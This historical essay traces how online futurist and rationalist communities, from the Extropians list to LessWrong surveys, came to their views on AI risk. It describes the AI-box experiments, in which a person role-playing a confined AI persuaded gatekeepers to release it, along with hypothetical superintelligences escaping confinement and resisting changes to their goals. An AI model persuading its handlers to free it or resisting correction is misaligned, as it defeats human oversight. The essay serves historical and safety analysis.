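# How enthusiast online communities formed and changed their beliefs about AI risk

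## What are these communities, and how can we know what they believed?

Since 1991, people who follow artificial intelligence mostly out of interest, and only sometimes for a living, have argued about its future on mailing lists, blogs, forums and social media. Their central question is whether machines will outthink humans and, if so, whether humanity will gain enormously or die out. Some people take part in several of these communities.

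### The worry and its vocabulary

These venues share a fear that people will build a very capable system and give it a goal that differs slightly from what they wanted, and that the system will pursue this goal so effectively that the difference does great damage before anyone can correct it. The system need not hate anyone or feel anything. Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands* had a version of this, in which robots ordered to make people happy take over large parts of the world to do so. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the story among the forerunners and also quotes a 2016 statement by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with seeing the problem in 1960. They say the risk comes from deploying something "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", since people may be unable to predict what it does or to undo it.

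Some terms recur in these discussions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and the singularity is a hypothetical period when machines that surpass humans cause change too fast to predict. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Members also share their AI timelines, forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and their P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

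A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone can expect AGI within five years and look forward to it, or expect it to take a century and still think it the greatest danger there is. A claim that a forum "became more worried about AI" could refer to a change in any one of these beliefs.

### The venues

The Extropians email list was the first of these communities. Max More and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute in 1990 to develop and spread a philosophy of improving the human condition through technology, according to the institute's *Support our future* page. The list followed in 1991. Its tone was libertarian and strongly in favour of technology, and AI was one interest among many. When More (1997) described the institute's magazine to prospective members in *Extropy Institute information*, he mentioned machine intelligence alongside smart drugs, artificial wombs,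 electronic money and advice on how to abolish income tax.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular poster who became the best-known voice on AI danger in these circles, wanted a more selective list. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (April 1999), he proposed one whose members he would screen himself, asking each candidate for a summary of their first post, so that "enthusiastic idiots" would not drive the serious people away. SL4 opened the following year, on 6 February 2000 according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for Shock Level Four, from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about the future are. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky wrote that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics. The closest thing to a head count is on SL4's chat page, according to which the chat room had a dozen or more people at any hour and overlapped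 considerably with the Extropians' room. In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning superintelligent AI designed to be safe and beneficial.

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Its general theme was how people reason badly and might reason better, and an early snapshot of the site lists 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog as the initial content for LessWrong, a site where readers could also register and publish. LessWrong became the centre of the rationalist community, the network of people and blogs devoted to reasoning well and long concerned with AI risk. *A Brief History of LessWrong* says that activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people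 declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it on new software. Its operators counted 4.2 million users in 2025.

Some people moved from each community to the next. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that Wei Dai, a prolific member, posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and to LessWrong from 2009.

The Effective Altruism Forum is closely related to LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. On its forum, AI risk competes for attention with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare. The forum opened in September 2014, according to the traffic analysis *effective altruism forum web traffic from google*, and it now runs on software that LessWrong's developers wrote and gave away, according to Manifund's funding page *lightcone infrastructure*.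 Activity on the forum rises and falls with the movement. LessWrong's operators wrote in their fundraising post *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that, as far as they could tell, activity fell more on the EA Forum than on LessWrong when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose leaders had funded EA projects, collapsed in 2022.

Reddit draws a different and much larger audience. It is divided into subreddits, each a forum on one subject with its own moderators and rules. r/Futurology covers all kinds of future technology, including energy and medicine. r/singularity is for people who expect AI to bring drastic change, many of whom look forward to it. Both have millions of subscribers. r/ControlProblem, named after the problem of keeping a superintelligence under human control, is far smaller and closer in outlook to LessWrong.

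AI Twitter, now on X, is a loose set of accounts belonging to researchers, executives, forum regulars and anonymous enthusiasts who post about AI and reply to one another. It has no founding date, membership list or moderators of its own. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, became well known there.

### The Extropians archive and its missing years

In 2026 a volunteer built a searchable interface for the Extropians archive. It first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Then a veteran of the list pointed out that its successor, extropy-chat, had its own archive, and the total rose to about 256,000 messages over some twenty years.

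Neither figure includes the early years, because the list was private then. Members paid to join and needed an author's permission to forward a message. On 25 July 1996, More mentioned in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in an archive. Nine days later, More wrote in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) that no archive existed for the first five years. Freeman did not expect a public archive of those years ever to appear, writing in *History/archive of list* (1996) that whoever published it would have to get consent from "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking.

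Yudkowsky learned of this only in June 1999, and in *Re: Nextropians* he likened the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria (Yudkowsky, 1999). The same day, More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of the messages since 1991 or 1992 and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. So the early record survived on private disks, at least until then.

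The public run therefore begins in July 1996, although some accounts wrongly give 1998. It extends to at least 25 October 2002, the date of a chat invitation titled *#Extropy Chat* (Astralos, 2002). Another gap, which one participant estimated at about a year and a half, separates the end of the old archive from the start of the extropy-chat archive.

Some records from the private period survive elsewhere. NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded one week's figures to a different mailing list, showing 24 messages from 21 people, a quiet spell after a very busy 1993. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong contributor, has pieced together most of the institute's magazine from 1988 to 1996. But the magazine contains only what an editor chose to print, so it is little evidence of how the argument went on the list.

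The gap makes it hard to tell who thought of an idea first. In the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalls that from the early 1990s list members were discussing many ideas now considered prophetic. He may well be right, but nobody without access to private files can check. Maxwell Tabarrok, who read the public messages for *a double feature on the extropians*, was surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk members had already covered in 1996. But the public record only begins in that year, and an idea may be older than its first appearance there.

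### What each kind of evidence misses

Even a complete archive would leave out subscribers who read a list for years, and perhaps changed their minds, but never posted. The people who do post contribute very unequally. In the 1994 figures, a single message, apparently More's, made up 18% of the week's text. Going public may also have changed what members were willing to write. Freeman thought one advantage of the old secrecy was that people could speak with some confidence that their views would not get back to an employer. Even if someone could measure a difference in tone between 1995 and 1997, it might reflect only the loss of secrecy and not a change in belief. Dates also need care, because the archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, covers 1,633 messages whose time stamps run from 1996 to 2036.

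Automated text analysis can cover far more messages than a researcher could read, but it is much better at finding topics than beliefs. The 2026 interface tags messages by keyword and groups those with similar content, so a group on superintelligence will contain posts by people who dreaded it and by people who eagerly awaited it. Emails also quote earlier emails, which can lead to words being attributed to the wrong person. More's soothing reply of June 1999 consists mostly of Yudkowsky's quoted outburst, so a crude count would attribute Yudkowsky's mention of the Library of Alexandria to More. Yudkowsky had ended his message by joking that he regretted he would now have to shoot his correspondent, which a program that scores hostility could easily count as hostile. Researchers can strip out quotations and train software to classify the stance of each post, but someone still has to check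 a sample by hand.

Surveys are a direct way to learn what people believe, but they cover only those who choose to respond. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports that LessWrong's community surveys received 166 responses in 2009, a peak of 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Activity on the site had recovered from its slump by 2020, so the fiftyfold drop in responses after 2016 does not reflect a similar drop in the site's size. Different people ran the surveys and presumably put different amounts of effort into finding respondents. In 2023 Screwtape had the survey advertised in one place after another to see how many responses each notice brought in. The responses arrived in waves, which suggests that the sample depended partly on where the notices went. The surveys are still useful, but a shift of a few percentage points between two of them is weak evidence that the community's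 beliefs changed.

Memoirs record motives, friendships and conversations at parties that the other sources lack, but they are written by people who know how the story turned out. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* follows one member from the Extropians through SL4 to LessWrong, and its author admits that the "timeline is fuzzy". The memoir says SL4 began to die down after a couple of years, yet Wei Dai was posting there until 2008. Some people may have drifted away while others stayed, but the memoir alone would give a misleading picture of how long SL4 mattered. The author, who stayed in the community for twenty years, also remembers eventually being persuaded by Yudkowsky's case that AGI is dangerous by default. This is evidence that the case persuaded at least one member, but people who found it weak and left have less reason to write memoirs about it.

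### Why a group's average belief moves

Two good surveys of a forum, taken some years apart, can show a rise in the share of members who fear AI even if nobody was persuaded. The natural explanation for such a rise is that members read the arguments and changed their minds, but the surveys alone don't establish this.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and 15% of them name AI as the top risk to humanity. Another 1,000 people then join, perhaps because the subject is in the news, and 45% of these new members name AI.

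| | People | Name AI as top risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Newcomers | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Whole forum | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The share of worried members has doubled, although none of the original members has changed their mind. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average belief caused by people joining or leaving. Departures alone can produce one. If nobody joins and 500 of the 850 unworried members lose interest and leave, the 150 worried members make up 30% of the 500 who remain. Persuasion could produce the same figure in a forum with fixed membership, but only if 150 unworried members became worried.

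Changes in membership can also hide persuasion. Suppose the share of a forum's 1,000 original members who worry about AI rises from 15% to 25%, while 1,000 newcomers join, of whom only 5% are worried. The forum then has 300 worried members out of 2,000, which is still 15%, so a survey would show no change.

The third cause is a change in the questions. The same people, even on the same day, will answer differently when asked which danger is most likely to kill everyone than when asked which one deserves more money. The list of options also matters. A survey that splits "AI" into "AI that escapes control" and "AI in the hands of bad people" divides the vote for AI, which may then lose first place even if no one has changed their mind.

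Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking the same people the same question again. This is hard for LessWrong, because only 30.7% of those who answered the 2023 survey's question about past participation said they had taken an earlier survey, and Screwtape could obtain data from only about half of the past surveys. An easier method is to compare veterans and newcomers within one survey. If the veterans answer much as the whole forum did years ago and the newcomers are far more worried, recruitment probably explains most of the rise. Even then, the veterans are a selected group, because people who lost interest in the subject have left and don't take the survey.

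## How did AI danger become a concern among early futurists online?

Many of the people who later warned about AI online started out wanting it as soon as possible. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who argued on the same mailing lists, gave an unfriendly description of the Extropians as computer geeks who wanted to push ahead with every kind of technology and get rid of governments, moral strictures and eventually humanity itself. Plenty of members were more cautious than that, but the usual question about a new technology was when it would arrive. In 1995, for example, seven Extropians made forecasts that included dates for unlimited lifespans and for self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Maxwell Tabarrok, who looked back at those forecasts, also found much of today's AI debate in the list's messages from 1996. His finding shows that the arguments were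 available by then, but not that the list as a whole was worried.

The fear was also older than the list. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) collected versions of the idea going back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, therefore gives the Extropians too much credit when it traces the whole present-day story of AGI and AI risk to them. By 1959 the statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism that futurists still argue about. A machine good enough at designing machines can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Good later called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it could end in utopia or extermination, and advised giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

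Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, brought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to the futurists in a 1993 essay, reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (2013). He expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Vinge wrote openly that humanity might become physically extinct. Many of his readers on the list were more interested in the intelligence explosion than in this risk.

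### The 1998 argument about speed

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. In 1998, he invited 34 people to comment on the idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

Most of the argument was about how fast things would go. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that most people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The boldest case for speed came from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he had written at 17. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that programs running on those computers then take over the research. The first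 doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point computing power becomes infinite.

Hanson replied that the scenario didn't fit history. If the speed of progress depended on how much thinking humanity did, then the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it hadn't. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of people in computer research would halve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was an illustration and not a plausible forecast, but said that the feedback was real. He added that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and hardware equal to a human brain, he could produce an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the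 Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

In his own contribution, Hanson gave a more general reason for doubt. People make the easiest improvements first, so when a mind becomes smarter, its next improvement is also harder to make. Students learn how to learn, but extra schooling eventually becomes less valuable. Computers had made engineers much more capable, but their design tasks had also grown harder, and hardware had kept improving at its usual pace.

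More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it. He argued that making a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it better, since even a very fast dog can't play chess. He also thought that needing money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies would hold a superintelligence back. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Yudkowsky answered both critics in *Singularity Analysis*, where he urged sceptics to study the details of the self-improving program he had in mind.

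Vinge was less committed than some of his readers. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff (the passage from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI). The second most likely, in his view, was no Singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up in some exasperation and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

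In hindsight, Bostrom's comment matters most for the history of AI risk. He wrote that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake, and that people were wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel in favour of a worthier goal. A superintelligence's only purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought the only implausible thing about such a machine was that anybody would choose to build it.

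### Would a smarter mind be a better one?

Yudkowsky, by contrast, believed at this time that there might be an objective morality, that no human knew what it was, and that the sensible course was to build minds that could find out. "I ain't got a clue," he told the list on 11 January 1999, adding that this was why he was building superintelligences. In 1982, Good had similarly suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy.

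The two views came into direct conflict in December 1998. On the 4th, Bostrom argued that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocents for a little fun. He reasoned that if it is also good that people now alive survive into the new era, then speed is not all that matters. If postponing the Singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chance of survival, he was fairly sure that waiting would be right. He wanted strong moral drives built into the machines, with a high value on human survival.

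Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers would get the values wrong and that a superintelligence would carry out their mistakes to the letter. If they gave it a rigid definition of "human" and told it to keep humans alive, people might live for billions of years, forbidden to change themselves or even relieve their boredom, and he would prefer a quick death to that. He thought fixed orders would amplify the programmers' errors, while a machine that looked for correct answers might cancel them out. He put the chance that imposed values would lead to paradise at 1%, and even that required a ban on enhancing human intelligence.

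This is close to what AI safety researchers now say about the difficulty of specifying goals. Yudkowsky already had much of the argument for danger in 1998, but he used it to argue *against* trying to make AI safe, because he trusted that a mind left to reason freely would work out what was right and act on it. Earlier in the exchange, he had written that if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", though he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

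Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He agreed that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by "good", but said it would not necessarily care, so its designers would have to make it care. Asked what would happen if they got the values wrong, he wrote, "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought they could reduce the risk with safeguards such as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive".

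Yudkowsky wanted to build a self-improving AI quickly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, before 2015, while his most realistic date for such an AI was 2020. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. Three months later, on 25 March 1999, another member, den Otter, attacked his position from a more libertarian direction. Den Otter argued that superintelligences, which the list called "Powers", were far more dangerous than nanotechnology, which he considered only a fairly dumb tool in the hands of fairly dumb people. He thought nobody who valued freedom should accept being at the mercy of a Power. He proposed escaping to Mars and doing almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

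Yudkowsky wrote the same day that how the Powers would treat humanity was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still wanted to take the chance, because he thought it was about ten times more likely to end well than all the other routes to a happy outcome combined. So at the height of his enthusiasm, his P(doom) was higher than that of many people who now campaign against AI, but he did not believe that careful design could improve the odds.

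### How Yudkowsky changed sides

The change happened in stages over several years. The Singularity Institute was founded to build advanced AI, and Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when it turned to studying the dangers instead. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that designers must take responsibility for the machine's goals. The main goal of his proposed AI would be to become friendlier, and it would treat its current idea of friendliness as a provisional estimate to be corrected with experience. This was already a retreat from his position in December 1998, although the AI was still supposed to keep looking for better answers than its programmers had.

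In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This made humanity's own wishes the standard, so the AI no longer had to discover a morality that existed independently of them. Burden and colleagues report that Yudkowsky regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

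Eliezer Yudkowsky described how his views changed in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in autumn 2008. In "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", he criticized his old belief that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. In "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", he explained how he gave up that belief. He began making a fallback plan in case he was wrong, and it gradually became his main plan without his ever saying outright that the original idea was mistaken. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he acknowledged that the AI he had been so eager to build could have destroyed the world.

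These posts are a memoir, with a memoir's weaknesses, but the starting point they describe matches the messages of 1998 and 1999. Yudkowsky gave up the premise that a smarter mind would automatically be a good one. Bostrom had questioned that premise on the list years earlier, and he later named the opposing principle the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The December exchange shows only that Yudkowsky had heard the objection and rejected it, so it isn't evidence that Bostrom persuaded him.

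Yudkowsky's other views changed much less. He still expected a sudden takeoff and still thought extinction was a serious possibility. Once he stopped believing that intelligence would supply good values, the same expectations led him to a different conclusion, because a rushed AI would have whatever goals its makers happened to give it.

### SL4 and the AI-box experiments

Much of this rethinking took place on SL4, a mailing list named after the fourth level of a scale of "shock levels" that Yudkowsky had published in 1999. Level 0 is the technology most people already live with. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred, level 2 interplanetary travel and medical immortality, and level 3 nanotechnology and human-level AI. Level 4 is the Singularity and the end of life as people know it. Yudkowsky thought that ideas more than one level above a person's own would usually frighten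 them, so SL4 was meant for people who could already discuss the Singularity calmly. People who thought the idea silly had little reason to join, so agreement on SL4 is weak evidence that the arguments would have persuaded outsiders.

The members disagreed about solutions. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed teaching machines to value human happiness by rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a machine which learned happiness from pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In June 2006 he argued that this was a general problem with the kind of learning Hibbard proposed, and that Hibbard could not escape it by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

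A more basic proposal was to keep a dangerous AI locked up. In 1970 Good doubted that people could rely on switching off the power, because a clever machine might first get a say in choosing its operators. Vinge in 1993 compared a confined AI to a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the person would surely come up with some "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally lead to escape. But in 2002 Nathan Russell, a member of SL4, said he could not imagine anything an AI might type that would make him release it, and Yudkowsky responded by offering to play the AI.

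Yudkowsky and Russell would talk by text for at least two hours. Russell, as the gatekeeper, had to keep paying attention but could refuse everything, for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer him rewards or make threats outside the game. Yudkowsky would win if Russell typed that he was letting the AI out, and Russell did. Later that year a second gatekeeper, David McFadzean, also started out certain that he would refuse but let the AI out.

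As agreed, neither side published the conversations. Yudkowsky said he didn't want readers to go through a transcript and announce that they would have done it differently. His supporters reasoned that if a human could, in one evening, persuade two people who had been confident they could resist, a superintelligence would presumably do better.

But sceptics had good reasons to remain unconvinced. Nobody outside could tell whether Yudkowsky had exploited a general human weakness or something peculiar to these two people, who moved in the same small circle and were interested in AI risk. Little was at stake for them, and giving in to an imaginary AI harms nobody. Yudkowsky later reported playing three more games for larger sums against people outside that circle, winning one and losing two. Three wins out of five is still impressive when the other player only has to keep saying no. The results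 show that a determined talker can sometimes get a gatekeeper to yield, but they are weak evidence of how a real laboratory would behave, with several people watching and real consequences.

The experiments soon reached the academic literature. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it. He said there was "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this, citing Yudkowsky's web page.

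### Who thought of the paperclips?

Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains the most famous example in the field, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He first uses it to illustrate that a machine's motives need not resemble a human's. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create such an AI by accident when they make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This answers the doubt Bostrom had raised about his park benches in 1998, because nobody would have to choose to build such a machine.

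Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003. Yudkowsky had already mentioned an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" on the Extropians list on 11 March that year. His message is the earliest public use that anyone has found, but it doesn't prove that he invented the example, because Bostrom must have submitted the paper well before the conference. Yudkowsky believes he described the idea in a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), both Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg said in a January 2026 discussion that they might have originated the example. Bostrom's park-bench example predates any known public mention of paperclips, so the underlying idea was in circulation by 1998.

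The meaning of the example has since shifted. In Bostrom's later work, as Burden and colleagues retell it, someone tells a superintelligence to make paperclips, and the lesson is that an AI can cause disaster by following instructions too thoroughly. This is the version most people know. A more modest instruction doesn't help much. If told to make exactly one million paperclips and stop, the machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting and to convert the planet into equipment for checking.

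Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something different. According to a historical note on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, he meant that people might give an AI one goal but the AI might develop a different one internally, which would look random to a human. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as opposed to an outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky now prefers the term "squiggles" because, in his version, people never gave the AI the goal of making paperclips.

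His March 2003 message doesn't make clear what he originally meant, because it mentions the paperclips in passing and doesn't explain how the machine came to have them as a goal. The difference matters because better instructions might prevent an outer failure but wouldn't prevent an inner one.

Bostrom, whose paper made the paperclip example famous, did not call for a halt either. He expected nanotechnology to be dangerous as well, and thought that a superintelligence could help humanity survive it. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which repeated Yudkowsky's earlier argument for haste but added a call for care.

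### The takeoff debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the dispute about speed, this time on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" imitates the sound of something going up all at once.

Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and not very different in design, yet humans went to the Moon, so a modest improvement in the right place can have enormous effects. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. He thought an AI might go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or even hours, inside one laboratory.

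Hanson looked to economic history. The world economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years since industry took hold. Another jump of similar size would have it doubling within weeks or months. Hanson was therefore open to extremely fast growth, but he doubted that one machine in one laboratory would capture all of it. Earlier jumps had spread across many people because innovators trade, copy one another and depend on outside suppliers. He also thought that intelligence consists mostly of many useful pieces of knowledge and technique, which no single team could assemble alone. He expected the jump to come from software copies of human brains, living and working in a competitive economy.

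The disagreement greatly affects what people should do. If Yudkowsky is right, the outcome depends on the goals of the first system to take off, and its makers get no second attempt. In Hanson's scenario, people have time to notice faults, and many AIs hold one another in check through law and trade. Someone can fully accept the paperclip argument and still not be very frightened if they believe no single machine can overpower all the rest.

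Neither man persuaded the other. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Hanson restated his view in a blog post, "AI Risk, Again". He argued that a sudden takeoff would require several unlikely things to happen together: one system must find a vastly better way to improve itself, its advantage must last and extend to nearly everything, its owners must fail to notice, and its goals must turn against them.

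More also continues to argue his side. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in 2025. In the January 2026 discussion he stressed the danger of *not* building AGI, which might help stop ageing before it kills everyone now alive. Other participants recommended several layers of imperfect safeguards instead of the near-perfect safety that Yudkowsky demands. Yudkowsky replied that today's AI systems are too opaque for anyone to make a superintelligence safe, and he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Mindplex's account of the discussion is by a writer who describes himself as firmly pro-AI, but More's argument still deserves an answer. If each year of delay means more deaths, the case for waiting depends on how much safety is gained in that year, a trade-off Bostrom put to the list in December 1998.

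## How did LessWrong readers' views of AI risk change?

Yudkowsky started LessWrong partly because he thought people who reasoned better would take the danger from AI more seriously. But when readers were surveyed in late 2011, nearly three years after the site opened, on which global disaster was most likely, only 180 of the 1,090 respondents (16.5%) chose "unfriendly AI", the site's name for a superintelligence whose goals are harmful to people. According to *2011 Survey Results*, engineered pandemics came first with 17.8%, and natural pandemics had another 8.2%. In 2012 AI dropped to third place with 13.5%, just behind environmental collapse and well behind engineered pandemics, which had 23%.

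The 2011 result started an argument on the site. One reader pointed out that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, the long series of essays in which Yudkowsky set out his views, and thought it looked bad for his institute that so few of them shared his main fear. Another replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink. In a reader's breakdown of one early survey, respondents in computing answered much like everyone else, with 14.4% choosing AI and 23.7% choosing engineered pandemics.

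### What the question left out

The survey asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". This category is mostly narrower than existential risk. It excludes an AI that takes permanent control but keeps everyone alive, like the one Yudkowsky worried about in 1998, and an AI that kills everyone in 2130. It is broader in one respect, because it includes a plague that kills 95% of humanity even if the survivors later rebuild everything.

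Many more respondents would probably have chosen AI if the question had not set a deadline. Respondents who gave a date for the Singularity in 2011 had a median guess of 2080, and a quarter of them guessed 2150 or later. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2150 could think it the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still have no reason to choose it, because it would arrive after the deadline. One respondent, who guessed 2350, gave roughly this explanation in the comments.

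How people rank the risks also depends on the size of the death toll they are asked about. An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The typical answer was 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and 5% for a superintelligent AI that does the same. The order reversed for human extinction, with 2% for the pandemic and 5% for AI. LessWrong's threshold of 90% lies between these two death tolls, so its readers may have been closer to Yudkowsky's view than their votes suggest.

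Each respondent could also name only one disaster as the likeliest, so the results don't distinguish someone who gave engineered pandemics a 10% chance and AI a 9% chance from someone who dismissed the idea of dangerous AI. The 2014 survey also asked people to rate their agreement with the mission of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, from 1 to 5. *2014 Survey Results* gives a median of 4 among 1,412 answers, so at least 706 people chose 4 or 5. Only 244 people named AI as the likeliest disaster, so at least 460 supported MIRI's mission without putting AI first.

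### The surveys from 2009 to 2025

The table shows the AI vote alongside two other questions that bear on AI risk. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | Responses | Named unfriendly AI | Named engineered pandemic | Median chance of a disaster killing over 90% by 2100 | Median date for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | – | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 20% | 2080 |
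| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23% | 20% | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 20% | 2089 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 20% | 2090 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 61 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 558 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 279 | – | – | 30% | 2040 |

The share of votes for AI hardly changed from 2011 to 2014. It fell three percentage points and then recovered nearly three, but these changes could easily be noise, since even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two points. The share stayed stable even though the respondents kept changing. Only about 39% of respondents in each of the 2012 and 2013 surveys said they had taken an earlier one. Newcomers divided their votes much as earlier respondents had.

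The 2016 survey results are not directly comparable with those from earlier years. A new organiser named that year's survey the "diaspora" survey and also sought responses from people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and communities. Responses doubled, but the additional respondents were not necessarily readers of the site. Many people also left questions blank. In *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four Politics*, only 1,692 of about 3,070 respondents say how interested they are in politics.

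After that the samples are small. The 2020 survey had 61 respondents, so each person accounted for 1.6 percentage points, and a share of 16% could easily be off by nine points. By 2024 the survey's list of traditional questions no longer included the choice of disaster. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which stayed open into January 2026, also left out the previous year's questions about chatbots, because someone with more experience of surveys had advised that 70 questions was about the most people would put up with. A shorter survey may well get more responses, but dropping questions makes it harder to follow any one belief over time.

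The column on the chance of disaster needs to be read carefully because the survey question was later reversed. The early surveys asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 *without* such a disaster, and the median answer was 80%, which the table shows as a 20% chance of disaster. The 2024 survey asked how likely humanity was not to make it. One respondent complained about that question's double negative, so a few people may have answered it backwards.

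This change of direction also explains a result that *2014 Survey Results* calls weird, which is that people who agreed with MIRI's mission scored lower on "P Global Catastrophic Risk". The label is almost certainly backwards, so the reported average of 72% would be the chance of avoiding disaster. That average was 68% in 2011 and 71% in 2012, and the community is very unlikely to have gone from mostly hopeful to mostly expecting disaster in a year without anybody noticing. If the label is reversed, people who agreed with MIRI's mission thought disaster more likely, as one would expect. The correlation was weak, at 0.17, and accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

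### Did reading LessWrong make people more worried?

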